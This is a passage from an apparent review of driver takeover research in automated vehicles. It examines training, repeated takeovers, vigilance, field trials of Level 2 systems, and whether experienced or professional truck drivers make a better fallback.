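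The results may also depend on who took part. New drivers have the most to learn, and Wang and colleagues accept that experienced drivers might gain less from the same course. Shaw and colleagues tested experienced drivers, but most were university staff and postgraduates. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the trainer knew which group each participant was in, so the trainer's enthusiasm may have influenced the results. The participants were also paid volunteers, and those who had just had a lesson on responsibility had an obvious reason to behave better than usual.

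### What eight-tenths of a second is worth

If the gain of about 0.8 seconds that Wang and colleagues found carried over to a real motorway, it would equal 29 metres of travel at 130 km/h. The true figure is uncertain because the study had so few participants. The published margins of error run from about 0.4 to 1.3 seconds, or 13 to 47 metres.

In some emergencies, braking 29 metres earlier is enough to prevent a collision. For example, a driver travelling at 130 km/h may be five seconds from a stationary obstacle, with no free lane alongside. If the driver starts braking hard (at 8 m/s²) after 3.5 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 75 km/h. If the driver starts braking 0.8 seconds sooner, which is 29 metres earlier at that speed, the car stops just short of the obstacle.

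Training can help much less when the driver has only two seconds. A driver who needs 2.15 seconds, the estimate given earlier for a typical urgent Level 3 takeover, hits the obstacle at the full 130 km/h. Responding 0.8 seconds sooner would reduce that to around 110 km/h. Training could not enable this driver to stop in time, because even instant braking would be too late.

Even the five-second example probably overstates the benefit of training. Wang and colleagues gave drivers six or ten seconds, and lessons about crashes and legal liability might make people choose to hurry when they have that much time. In a tighter emergency, untrained drivers would hurry too, so the advantage of training could shrink.

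The improvement in lane keeping is small by comparison, about a tenth of the space a car has on each side in a motorway lane.

In the meta-analysis described earlier, holding a device delayed drivers by roughly as much time as this course saved. A rule against handheld devices might therefore be a cheaper way to get about the same benefit, if people obeyed it.

### The trial that is missing

One experiment could settle most of this, though it would be expensive. Researchers would recruit ordinary licence holders of all ages and randomly assign them to a course with practice, a course of the same length without practice, or no course. Comparing the two courses would show whether the practice itself helps. Some people would return the next day and others after six months, without knowing that they would have to take over. They would ride long enough to relax, with something to read, and then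 face a single emergency unlike any in their training. Half might get a request to take over with five seconds to spare, and the other half no warning that the automation had failed. The main result would be the proportion of all participants, including those who never responded, who hit the obstacle.

Payre, Cestac and colleagues already used parts of this design in *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery*. They put 113 people in a simulator, gave them either simple or elaborate training, had some do another task during the automated drive, and made them take over in an emergency. That is more than twice as many people as Wang and colleagues tested, but still too few to count crashes reliably.

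If a fifth of untrained drivers crashed and training halved that rate, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two groups after both delays would require 800 people in total, and the full design would need several times as many. With only 16 people in each group, the same rates would have produced about three crashes among untrained drivers and two among trained drivers.

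## What repeated takeovers and long use of automation do to drivers

Owners who never take a course still learn from using the car. Each takeover gives them practice, but each uneventful hour in between gives them a reason to stop expecting trouble. So whether experienced users make a better fallback than new ones depends on what they have experienced and over how long.

### From the first takeover to the fourth

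In the meta-analysis described earlier, drivers responded about a second faster in their second takeover than in their first. By the second, they were familiar with the signal, what they had to do and which control switches the automation off. They also knew that something was likely to happen on the drive, and often roughly what. Knowing the procedure should help for as long as the driver remembers it, but the expectation comes mostly from the experiment, because drivers on real roads don't face several emergencies in an hour.

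Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, studied 20 people in a Wizard-of-Oz car in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. None of the takeovers was urgent. The drivers resumed control faster as they gained experience, and the researchers concluded that people need several takeovers before they can do it easily. But during the same trip, most of the drivers also began to pay less attention and do other things while the car drove itself.

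Drivers don't always clearly improve with repeated takeovers. On the Gothenburg ring road, Pipkorn and colleagues found no significant change over four takeover requests in how much drivers watched the road, before or after taking over. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) also gave 30 drivers four requests each on public roads. Their responses depended more on where they were looking when the request came than on how many requests they had already had. All the drivers switched off the automation within ten seconds.

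*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) reports 304 takeovers, some requested and some voluntary, by 104 people wearing virtual reality headsets. The researchers classed a response to a request as safe if it came within 3.55 seconds. At any moment within that time, people who had been through a change of control before were an estimated 2.3 times as likely to respond as people who had not. Ansar and Farooq do not mark this effect as statistically significant.

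They also report that drivers controlled their speed more steadily with each voluntary takeover. An index of unsteadiness averaged 0.84 for the first takeover, 0.68 for the second and 0.59 for later ones. But these averages come from 109 first takeovers, 37 second ones and only 14 later ones, and people who chose to take over repeatedly may have been steadier drivers from the start.

The participants knew in advance what they would have to do, and their average response time was 2.63 seconds. Ansar and Farooq multiplied this by 1.35, a correction used in earlier work to estimate how long a surprised driver would take, and got 3.55 seconds. If the correction is about right, surprise adds 0.9 seconds to a driver's response time, nearly as much as practice saves in the meta-analysis.

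A small simulator experiment suggests that drivers' preparation for a takeover depends on whether they can anticipate the failure. DeGuzman (2019) taught 16 people to recognise situations in which the automation would fail, then exposed them to those failures and to unpredictable ones, such as a mechanical fault. When they could anticipate a failure, they changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when they could not.

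Some researchers now avoid repeated trials for this reason. In *Highly automated driving*, researchers gave each of 113 drivers some training and then a single critical takeover, because they expect such events to be rare on real roads. They cite earlier research in which repetition reduced both reaction times and collisions. Regulators who want to know how owners will cope with an emergency should therefore look at first attempts and treat averages over several attempts as optimistic.

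### Forty minutes of watching

Within a single drive, attention can fade faster than skill improves. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee and colleagues (2018) asked people to watch for hazards for 40 minutes from the driver's seat of a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they missed many more hazards and took longer to respond to those they noticed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, so the decline in attention was not due to the work being restful.

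The vigilance problem that Bainbridge described in control rooms applies directly to Level 2 drivers and safety drivers. A Level 3 user has no duty to keep watching, so any harm from a long drive must come from something else, such as drowsiness or becoming absorbed in a film.

Two simulator studies found that people drove worse after longer periods of automation. One compared ten minutes with an hour, and the other compared 25 minutes with 50. According to *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), the longer periods led to harder swerves and more collisions or losses of control. Pipkorn's team then looked for similar after-effects in a real car.

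On a test track, 17 Volvo employees followed another car towards a set of cones laid out like roadworks. They first drove through the cones by hand, and later did so after 4.5 minutes and after 14 minutes of simulated automation, in varying order. During the automation, they played a game on a tablet until the takeover request came.

| | Driving by hand | After 4.5 minutes of automation | After 14 minutes of automation |
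|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to switch off the automation | – | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Average time to collision when they began to steer | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Average top speed near the cones | 65 km/h | 68 km/h | 68 km/h |
| Average peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

Nobody crashed. Drivers started steering slightly earlier after automation than after driving manually, but they went through the cones a little faster and less smoothly. The longer period of automation mainly affected how quickly they took over. Four of the 17 drivers failed to switch off the automation on the first try because they clicked the two buttons on the wheel instead of holding them down. Without those four, the average takeover time after 14 minutes of automation falls to 3.12 seconds. Most of the extra delay therefore came from an awkward control and would probably disappear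 with regular use.

The timing of the request may explain much of the difference from the simulator results. On the track, the request came five to seven seconds before the cones were visible, so most drivers had their hands on the wheel by the time the cones appeared. In many simulator experiments, the request and the obstacle appear together. The test-track drivers had also driven through the cones twice by hand, and this practice could have hidden some of the harm. Rydström and colleagues likewise found close to negligible after-effects in real traffic, again with calm handovers.

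These results are reassuring for a short trip in a traffic jam that ends with an early takeover request, but they provide little evidence about how a driver would respond after two hours of watching films.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Keeping a driver's eyes on the road solves only part of the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees supervise a car that steered and kept its distance from the car in front almost perfectly, at up to 70 km/h on a Swedish test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead. Participants could also have seen the object while rounding a bend, about 14 seconds before they reached it, but the car in front then hid it again.

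In the first of three experiments, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise the car but no reminders. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself this time. Six people steered round the obstacle, but only one did so before the automatic braking began.

To try to fix the problem, the researchers had 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility, and reminded them if they looked away for too long. The drivers no longer took very long glances away from the road, but this time the car did not brake for the bag, and five of them hit it.

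In the third experiment, 60 people attended a half-hour class, in most cases at least a day before the drive. The class included a video showing that the car would not detect some obstacles. Everyone got reminders to watch the road, and half also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen people hit the bag or the inflatable car, nine of the 30 who got hands-on-wheel reminders and seven of the 30 who did not.

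Victor and colleagues report that 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) in the last two experiments crashed with their eyes on the object. They suggest that these drivers expected the car to act. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 out of 7, against 3.8 for the others. One said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop." The researchers compare the mistake to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

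A short hesitation can cause such a crash. If an obstacle appears three seconds ahead at 70 km/h, a driver who brakes hard (at 8 m/s²) must start within about 1.8 seconds to avoid hitting it. Waiting a second to see whether the car will brake uses more than half of that time.

The expectation account is plausible, but the experiments do not fully establish it. Participants rated their trust after the event, so those who had crashed may have been rationalising their behaviour. Nobody faced the same obstacles while driving manually, and some of the 21 might have crashed without automation too. Inattention also played a part. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of those who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who didn't. The obstacles were also soft, and two of the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had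 decided not to intervene.

Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), provides stronger support. It reports that nobody crashed when an automated system issued a takeover request before the same event. Once people had taken over, they knew they had to avoid the obstacle themselves. The request also gave them time to prepare, so expectation may not explain the whole difference.

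Apart from one drift out of lane in the second experiment, the car drove almost perfectly for everyone until the obstacle appeared. No group had a much less reliable car, so the experiments cannot show how much of the drivers' trust came from the ride rather than from beliefs they already held. Victor and colleagues suspect that experiencing a car that makes no mistakes can override what people learned in a class.

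### A month with the car

Most evidence over longer periods comes from cameras in Level 2 cars that researchers lend to people for a few weeks. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), 14 people who had never used such a system drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. According to Malay Mail (2024), they covered more than 19,300 kilometres with the system on and received 3,858 warnings about their attention, or about one every five kilometres. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

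Many drivers using partial automation quickly learned the timing of its warnings, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Practice made these drivers good at silencing the warning. The IIHS president said the system could train people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". In the interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla user recalled, "There's been a few times I forgot to do the nudging."

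*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial of what drivers did instead of watching the road. The researchers lent Volvos to 29 commuters around Boston for four weeks each, and divided them into three groups because Volvo dealers had updated the software twice during the trial. They compared how often people driving on motorway-type roads handled a phone, ate, groomed themselves or did other tasks with their hands and eyes.

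| Share of time doing such a task | Driving by hand, weeks 1–2 | Driving by hand, weeks 3–4 | Level 2, weeks 1–2 | Level 2, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 people) | 12% | 17% | 6% | 19% |
| Group B (10 people) | 13% | 10% | 7% | 25% |
| Group C (9 people) | 15% | 19% | 32% | 34% |

Groups A and B were more careful with the automation on than off in the first fortnight, and less careful in the second. Group C were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. They also used the system for 18 hours in the first fortnight, compared with about two hours in each of the other groups. They may have become less careful in the same way within days, but their training had also differed, with more emphasis on the system's benefits.

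The figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. In the second fortnight, the ten people in group A used the Level 2 system for a total of one hour, and those in group B for about 36 minutes, so one person eating for a long time could noticeably change a percentage. Group B's increase came from tasks like eating and grooming, while their use of electronics with the system on fell.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) was based on an earlier analysis of group A. By the end of the month, the chance of seeing a driver disengaged with the system on had more than doubled, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. The later trial supports the broad finding that people pay less attention with this sort of automation, but it does not give a reliable estimate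 of how quickly the change happens. The cars dated from 2017 and checked for hands on the wheel, so drivers may behave differently in newer cars that use cameras to monitor their eyes.

These drivers had borrowed their cars, and owners may go further. IIHS also surveyed about 600 owners of Cadillacs, Nissans, Infinitis and Teslas who regularly used partial automation. It reported in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* that many of these owners treated their cars as self-driving. A single survey can't show whether months of use made them complacent or whether trusting people are more likely to use the system.

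### Whether driving skill fades

Years of letting the car steer might also make people worse at steering, but there is little direct evidence of this in car owners. On the test track and in rush-hour traffic, researchers measured after-effects in the first moments of manual driving after minutes of automation. The month-long trials recorded where people looked and what they did with their hands, but not how well they could swerve.

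The expectation that drivers' skills will fade is largely inferred from pilots and plant operators, and even the evidence from pilots is mixed. In 2014 Casner and colleagues reported testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly well by hand, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If drivers are similar, they will still be able to steer but may get worse at anticipating traffic.

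Drivers anticipate hazards less while Level 2 automation is on. In the simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people driving by hand mostly acted before a hazard had fully developed. With hands-off automation, they acted later and had less time to spare. The experiment compared the same people in both modes, so it shows that they used their ability to anticipate less with automation on, not that they had lost any of it.

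Motorists also get much more manual practice than airline pilots. The Boston commuters drove by hand for more than three-fifths of their time on motorway-type roads, even with automation available. Few drivers practise emergency swerves, so they have little skill of that kind to lose. People who learn to drive in automated cars and never get the years of ordinary driving that today's experienced motorists have may be the greater worry, but that too is a prediction.

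Finding out how long use of automation changes drivers would require a study that follows first-time owners for two years or more. Stapel, Happee and colleagues recorded people for a month without assistance before giving them two months with it, so they could compare each driver with their own earlier behaviour. A longer study could use the same comparison, but it would also need a control group driving the same car with the automation disabled, because people's driving changes over two years anyway.

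After a week, six months and two years, different members of each group would go to a test track. They would first face a sudden hazard while driving by hand. Those with automation would then ride until they relaxed, when the system would fail once without warning. If long-term users drove badly by hand, they would have lost skill. If they drove well by hand but responded late to the failure, the problem would be their expectations of the car.

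### Practice at taking over and practice at doing nothing

Repeated takeovers make drivers faster at taking over, while long use of automation makes them less attentive. These findings are compatible because the two kinds of experience teach drivers different things. Someone who has to take over four times in an hour learns that they have to be ready to intervene, but a month without incident teaches a driver that the car can manage without their help.

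Two simulator experiments in Munich came close to comparing the effects of repeated takeovers with those of long use of automation. Forty-five people each made five trips in a Level 2 car along the same city commute over 9 to 13 days. For 22 people, the car handled everything. For the other 23, it reached its limits five times on each trip and gave them four seconds' notice to take over. Near the end of the last trip, the car drove towards a construction barrier in its lane without braking or giving a warning.

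| | Car had handled everything (22 people) | Car had regularly asked for help (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted only after passing a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before the barrier | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who were used to helping the car trusted it less and reacted sooner (p = 0.039). On the whole, they had not learned to wait for a request, even though the car had always issued one before. The two experiments took place several months apart, without random assignment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. There were also too few crashes to compare. Drivers could easily see the barrier nearly six seconds ahead, which gave them much more time than many silent failures would.

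Experiencing one failure may not prepare drivers for the next. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane about 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag. Six of the 16 drivers did not respond to the drift, and five later hit the bag. If nobody intervened, the car eventually steered back by itself, so the drivers who did nothing may have learned that it would correct itself.

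Planned handovers at motorway exits should teach Level 3 users where the controls are and how long they need to get ready. They give no practice in noticing a failure that occurs without warning, and may strengthen users' belief that the car will always alert them when they need to take over.

As automation improves, drivers will take over less often for the amount they use the system. Suppose an owner travels 15,000 kilometres a year with the system on. If the car needs help every 50 kilometres, the owner takes over 300 times a year, but if it needs help every 15,000 kilometres, the owner takes over only once. After a year, the second owner has little more practice at taking over than on the day they bought the car, and is much less likely to be expecting it.

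## Whether experienced and professional drivers take over better

In an emergency, an owner with little practice at taking over has to rely on skills from ordinary driving, and some people have far more of these than others. The new drivers in Wang and colleagues' training experiment had each driven less than 5,000 kilometres, a distance many truck drivers cover in a month. Few experiments have directly compared new drivers with professional ones, though it seems natural to expect the professionals to be the better fallback.

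### New and experienced motorists

Experience seems to help most once a driver has started to steer. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 novices with 25 experienced drivers in a moving simulator. All of them had to take over from a Level 3 car in two conflict situations, in traffic of either ten or thirty vehicles per kilometre. The experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and swerved less sharply.

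*Highly automated driving* reviews earlier work and describes the same pattern. Experienced drivers consistently drove better than novices after a takeover but took about as long to respond. This would make sense if reaching for the controls is almost a reflex and the difficult part comes afterwards.

Novices tend to be younger as well as less practised, so such comparisons don't show that experience accounts for the whole difference. Steadier steering is also only an indirect sign of safety. Some results also vary from place to place. Drivers in Dai and colleagues' experiment took over sooner in denser traffic, whereas in the meta-analysis described earlier, other traffic slowed takeovers by about 0.4 seconds. Dai and colleagues suggest that driving culture may play a part.

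The researchers also looked at drivers' posture during takeovers and identified turning the wheel sharply and steering with one hand as risky. Both can leave the driver badly placed if the airbag goes off.

### Memory, coordination and mileage

*Highly automated driving* examines which drivers crash. Its 113 participants, aged 20 to 60, read a scrolling text for about six minutes while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary one, and the car issued a takeover request, giving participants eight seconds to respond. Two faster cars were coming up in the left-hand lane, and the first was in the blind spot three seconds after the request.

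Fifty people had a collision, mostly with the first of the faster cars. Of the 63 who avoided one, most (41) braked first, stopping or slowing down a lot, and moved over after both cars had passed. The other 22 merged between the two cars.

The participants had also taken nine tests of memory, attention and coordination. The researchers looked for the combination of test results, age, years since passing the driving test and annual mileage that best predicted who would avoid a collision. The table gives the change in the odds of avoiding a collision, where the odds are the number of people who avoid one for each person who has one.

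| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of avoiding a collision |
|---|---|
| Spatial memory (repeating a sequence of squares on a grid) | +56% |
| Coordination (following a moving ball with a mouse) | +42% |
| Annual mileage (about 17,600 km a year) | +24% |
| Ability to ignore distracting arrows | −30% |
| Ability to cancel a response already under way | −34% |

In this group, 56 per cent avoided a collision. The extra mileage would raise a driver's chance of avoiding one from 56 to about 61 per cent, and the better memory would raise it from 56 to about 66 per cent. Age and years since the driving test did not improve the prediction.

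Surprisingly, the last two rows show that people who were better at suppressing distractions crashed more often. The researchers suggest that these people concentrated harder on the text and were slower to turn their attention back to the road after the text stopped. If so, this ability could be a handicap in a Level 3 car.

The evidence for this ranking is weak, however. The researchers tried all 32,767 possible combinations of 15 measures and kept the one that worked best for these same drivers. It classified 71 per cent of them correctly, but guessing that everybody would avoid a collision would have been right for 56 per cent. To rule out chance, they shuffled the data for the five chosen measures, but they did not repeat the search that had chosen them. Of the individual measures, only spatial memory and the ability to cancel a response differed between people who crashed and people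 who did not, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The study gives some reason to doubt that experience matters most, but it does not justify giving licence applicants a memory test. It also left out five other people because of technical problems or because they took over improperly, for example by losing control or not responding at all, and a regulator would want to know about those improper takeovers.

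### Crash records and age

An employer or insurer might prefer to choose drivers by their accident record. Lin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving*, tested 48 people in nine emergencies each on a simulated city road. Travelling at 50 km/h, the drivers had three, four or five seconds' warning of a broken-down car ahead, and vehicles or motorcycles on both sides left them little room to swerve. Before the warning, they had been reading the news, watching a video or doing nothing in particular.

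Drivers with two or fewer accidents braked sooner than those with three or more. Even a small delay matters because, at 50 km/h, a driver with three seconds' warning has to start braking hard (at 8 m/s²) within about 2.1 seconds to stop in time.

An accident count is only a rough measure of ability, because it also depends on how far and where someone drives. If the count includes crashes during the nine test emergencies, the comparison is partly circular, because late braking would have helped put people in the high-risk group.

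Age also does little to predict how well drivers take over. The meta-analysis of takeover times found no clear effect of age, and *Highly automated driving* cites a second meta-analysis in which age explained little of the variation in performance. Some single studies found that younger drivers reacted faster, while others found no difference. Results for men and women are also inconsistent, with men slower in one study and women slower in another. There is therefore little support for an upper age limit for fallback drivers, at least below the oldest ages, for which there is hardly any evidence.

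### Twenty truck drivers on a test track

Truck drivers have reacted very quickly in some experiments. The most realistic of these, Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth's *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving* (2020), used a real Mercedes-Benz truck with a prototype Level 3 system. The researchers approached 60 haulage and logistics firms and recruited 27 professional drivers, none of whom worked for the manufacturer. They excluded seven from the analysis, mainly because their eye-tracking data did not match the truck's records. The remaining 20 were all men, with an average age of 47, and drove about 64,000 kilometres a year.

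The track was a 12-kilometre oval at Papenburg in Germany, with five lanes and other traffic. The truck drove itself at 90 km/h along the straights, and the men drove it by hand round the steep bends. While the automation was on, they could play a quiz that involved finding German cities on a map, using a tablet fixed to the centre console.

There were three kinds of takeover. Before each bend, the truck showed a yellow warning with a ten-second countdown. At other times, with nothing apparently wrong, it showed a red warning, which meant the driver should take over at once. In the third kind, the red warning came as the steering wheel turned by about 19 degrees and the truck jerked roughly 20 centimetres to the right across its lane. A safety engineer in the back triggered this only when no other vehicle was near.

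| Takeovers with hands off the wheel | Number | Average time to touch the wheel | Average time to first reaction | Slowest first reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow warning before a bend | 67 | 0.71 s | 1.22 s | 2.31 s |
| Red warning, truck driving normally | 53 | 0.77 s | 1.11 s | 2.31 s |
| Red warning as the truck swerved | 42 | 0.71 s | 0.84 s | 1.58 s |

Over all 162 takeovers, the drivers first reacted after an average of 1.09 seconds, in which the truck covered 27 metres. They reacted faster in these test laps than in the two tutorial laps before them, which had included seven takeovers. They reacted no more slowly to their first swerve than to later ones. Playing the quiz in the last two seconds before the warning made no measurable difference to their reaction time.

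Lotz and colleagues had earlier recorded 755 urgent takeovers by truck drivers in a simulator, which took 1.35 seconds on average. They report that 99.7 per cent took between 0 and 2.82 seconds. The upper limit is the average plus three standard deviations, which covers 99.7 per cent of takeovers only if the times follow a symmetrical bell curve. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so this range probably understates how long the slowest drivers took.

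### What the fast times leave out

Lotz and colleagues suggest that professional experience may explain the truck drivers' fast reactions, but they tested no car drivers, and several features of their experiment would have produced fast times from any driver. The difference between their 1.09 seconds and the 2.15 seconds estimated earlier for a typical urgent Level 3 takeover therefore doesn't show that truck drivers are twice as fast.

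The drivers knew that a warning could come at any moment. They had practised, and the truck drove itself for less than three minutes at a time before the next bend. They were free to ignore the quiz, and some did. In about half of the takeovers before a bend, they were already looking at the road. Car drivers in similar circumstances are also fast. In the manufacturers' road tests mentioned earlier, people supervising an automated car took over after 1.14 seconds on average.

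The threshold for a reaction was low as well. The clock stopped when the driver moved a pedal by 5 per cent of its travel or applied one newton-metre of torque to the steering wheel, which is not much more than a firm touch. When the truck swerved, the driver may just have tensed against the movement. Lotz and colleagues accept that this reaction could be instinctive, and that a quick reaction doesn't mean the driver has worked out what to do.

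The drivers also had nothing to avoid, because the track's safety rules did not allow obstacles at that speed. The truck could not record its lane position precisely enough to show how well anyone steered. The experiment therefore shows how soon an alert truck driver can begin to act, but not whether he would have stopped short of a stranded car. Lotz and colleagues, two of whom worked for the truck's manufacturer, say the times are probably about as fast as possible and expect slower ones after long periods of automation.

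### Truck and car drivers in the same simulator

Bo Zhang, who also led the meta-analysis, came closer to a direct comparison in *Taking Back the Wheel* (2021), which compares 22 truck drivers with 18 experienced car drivers who had never driven a truck. Both groups used the same moving simulator in the Netherlands, fitted with a truck cab for the truck drivers and a car body for the car drivers. They travelled in a platoon, with their automated vehicle following just 0.8 seconds behind a vehicle that a person was driving.

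During the automated drive, the participants watched the road, used a handheld tablet or rested with their eyes closed. The vehicle then asked them to press a button to take over when they felt ready. In some drives, the vehicle in front braked sharply three seconds after they pressed the button.

| Average | Car drivers | Truck drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take over after watching the road | 2.66 s | 2.45 s |
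| Time to take over after using the tablet | 4.43 s | 5.53 s |
| Time to take over after resting with eyes closed | 4.26 s | 5.42 s |
| Time to brake, after watching the road | 1.15 s | 0.95 s |
| Time to brake, after using the tablet | 1.86 s | 1.03 s |
| Peak braking, after using the tablet | 6.8 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² |

Overall, the two groups did not clearly differ in how long they took to take over (p = 0.12). The truck drivers noticed the request as quickly as the car drivers but were slower to get their hands to the button. Video showed some of them changing their glasses, closing down the tablet or adjusting the seat first. The truck drivers were also eight years older on average and sat in a larger cab. They had no reason to hurry, so these times don't show how fast they could have been. In a second experiment, Zhang fixed the tablet to a mount, and truck drivers then moved their hands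 much sooner.

After using the tablet, the professional truck drivers braked 0.8 seconds sooner than the car drivers, a difference as large as the improvement from the best training course described earlier. Zhang attributes this to the truck drivers' training and expertise, and perhaps to their knowledge that a heavy vehicle is harder to stop.

Foot position is also a possible, simpler explanation. In the drives without a braking event, car drivers pressed the accelerator within about a second and a half of taking over, while truck drivers coasted for five to eight seconds to let the gap grow. In the drives where the vehicle in front braked after three seconds, many car drivers therefore probably had a foot on the accelerator and many truck drivers did not. Coasting is a good habit that may well come from experience, but it is not the same as reacting faster.

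The truck drivers' peak braking never exceeded 6.22 m/s², and their average peak after using the tablet was almost as high. This suggests that many of them were braking as hard as the simulated truck could, although Zhang describes their braking as less aggressive. From 80 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 6.1 m/s² has to start about 0.2 seconds earlier than one that brakes at 7 m/s² to stop at the same point. That difference cancels out the advantage the truck drivers had when they had been watching the road. Nobody in either group crashed, and the two groups came about equally close to a collision.

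For the first ten seconds after using the tablet, the truck drivers also kept to their lane less well than the car drivers. The two groups were in separate experiments, with different vehicles and speeds (80 km/h for trucks and 100 km/h for cars), so none of these differences can be attributed to the drivers alone.

Resting may be more dangerous than using a tablet. In Zhang's second experiment, one truck driver crashed into the braking vehicle after resting with eyes closed, while nobody crashed after watching the road or using the mounted tablet.

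### Real platoons and longer drives

A display can distract professional drivers at the wrong moment, just as it can distract car drivers. In *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving*, Castritius, Schubert and colleagues (2021) studied ten truck drivers with an average of 14 years in the job. After lessons and practice in a simulator, on a test track and in traffic, the drivers drove a two-truck platoon on the motorway between Munich and Nuremberg. The second truck used Level 2 automation, so its driver had to watch the road.

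In the 30 seconds after the platoon split up and the driver of the second truck had to take over, that driver looked at the display 42 per cent of the time and at the road ahead 55 per cent. The driver of the first truck looked at the display about as much. Castritius and colleagues point out that if both drivers look at the display at once, nobody in the platoon is watching the road. They recommend testing displays that project the information onto the windscreen.

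The drivers did not report feeling sleepier in the platoon than when driving a truck by hand, although truck drivers in an earlier study did. The result is weak evidence about a normal night shift, because there were only ten drivers and they knew that a researcher was on board with one of them.

A driver's skill may also matter little in a platoon when the gap is very short. Zhang cites Japanese experiments in which people had to brake as soon as the brake lights of the truck in front came on. They took about 0.6 seconds to respond, even though they were expecting the signal. The gap was only 0.45 seconds, so they could avoid a collision only by braking harder than the truck in front.

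Longer automated drives seem to affect professional drivers much as they affect others. In *Assessing the effect of long-automated driving operation, repeated take-over requests*, Samani, Mishra and Dey (2022) at the University of Memphis put licensed commercial drivers through a 40-minute simulator experiment. After every takeover, their driving differed significantly from continuous manual driving, and the difference was greater after 30 minutes of automation. They reacted faster with repeated takeovers, as ordinary motorists do. Age and driving history also affected their reaction times.

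There is even less evidence about bus drivers. Brookhuis and de Waard tested 25 of them in the simulator experiment mentioned earlier and did not think a conventional licence was enough.

### The American study of 100 commercial drivers

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute is running a larger study for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses in the United States. When Hallquist (2024) described the plans in *Human Factors in ADAS and ADS-Equipped CMVs*, the institute was still recruiting drivers and had no results. The agency had budgeted for the work to run until the 2025 financial year and promised a technical report and a public dataset.

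The researchers plan to have 50 drivers use a simulated Level 2 truck and 50 use a simulated Level 3 truck. In their first drive, the Level 2 drivers will do set tasks such as texting, reading or reaching for an object, sometimes where there is a hidden hazard. In their second, they will search through a stack of cargo documents whenever they think it is safe. The Level 3 drivers will watch a training video or complete a puzzle, and later do whatever they like, until the truck signals them to take over. The researchers want to find out which warnings work best, which drivers cope best and how many seconds' notice a driver needs.

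All the drivers return for a second session that includes a 20-minute computer course. According to FMCSA's *Supporting Statement Part A*, half take the course before they drive and half take it midway, so the researchers have a period of untrained driving for comparison. One weakness is that few drivers will be new to the automation, because most will have encountered it in the first session.

The study should provide much better evidence about commercial drivers, especially if it reports the slowest responses as well as the averages. But it includes no ordinary motorists, so it can't show whether professionals take over better.

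The NTSB (2022), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, supported the research but did not expect professional drivers to be free of the problems it had found in car drivers. It told the regulator that the lessons about complacency "translate directly" to commercial vehicles, and that training should complement driver monitoring, not replace it.

### What might make a professional better

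If truck drivers do turn out to be a better fallback, it will matter why, because only some of the possible reasons would apply in every vehicle.

Mileage is the most obvious difference between professional and other drivers. Lotz and colleagues' drivers covered roughly 50,000 kilometres a year more than many motorists. If the estimate in *Highly automated driving* is right and holds for a difference that large, the extra mileage would raise the chance of avoiding a collision in that emergency from 56 to about 70 per cent. That would be a large improvement, but about three drivers in ten would still crash, and the calculation applies the estimate to mileages well above those of most drivers it was based on. Automation could also reduce the advantage, because trucks would first drive themselves on motorways, where Lotz and colleagues' drivers did about a third of their mileage.

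Selection is another possible reason. People who crash often or dislike driving may leave the job or lose their licence, so those who remain could be better drivers whatever their mileage. Research that Zhang reviews found truck drivers more cautious than car drivers and less likely to make errors or break rules, though some of it relies on drivers' own reports. The drivers in these experiments were also volunteers, and a haulier may be more willing to lend researchers its best drivers.

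The type of vehicle matters too. A truck driver sits higher, in a larger cab, and has learned to leave more room because a truck takes longer to stop. Some of that caution may disappear when the same person gets into a car.

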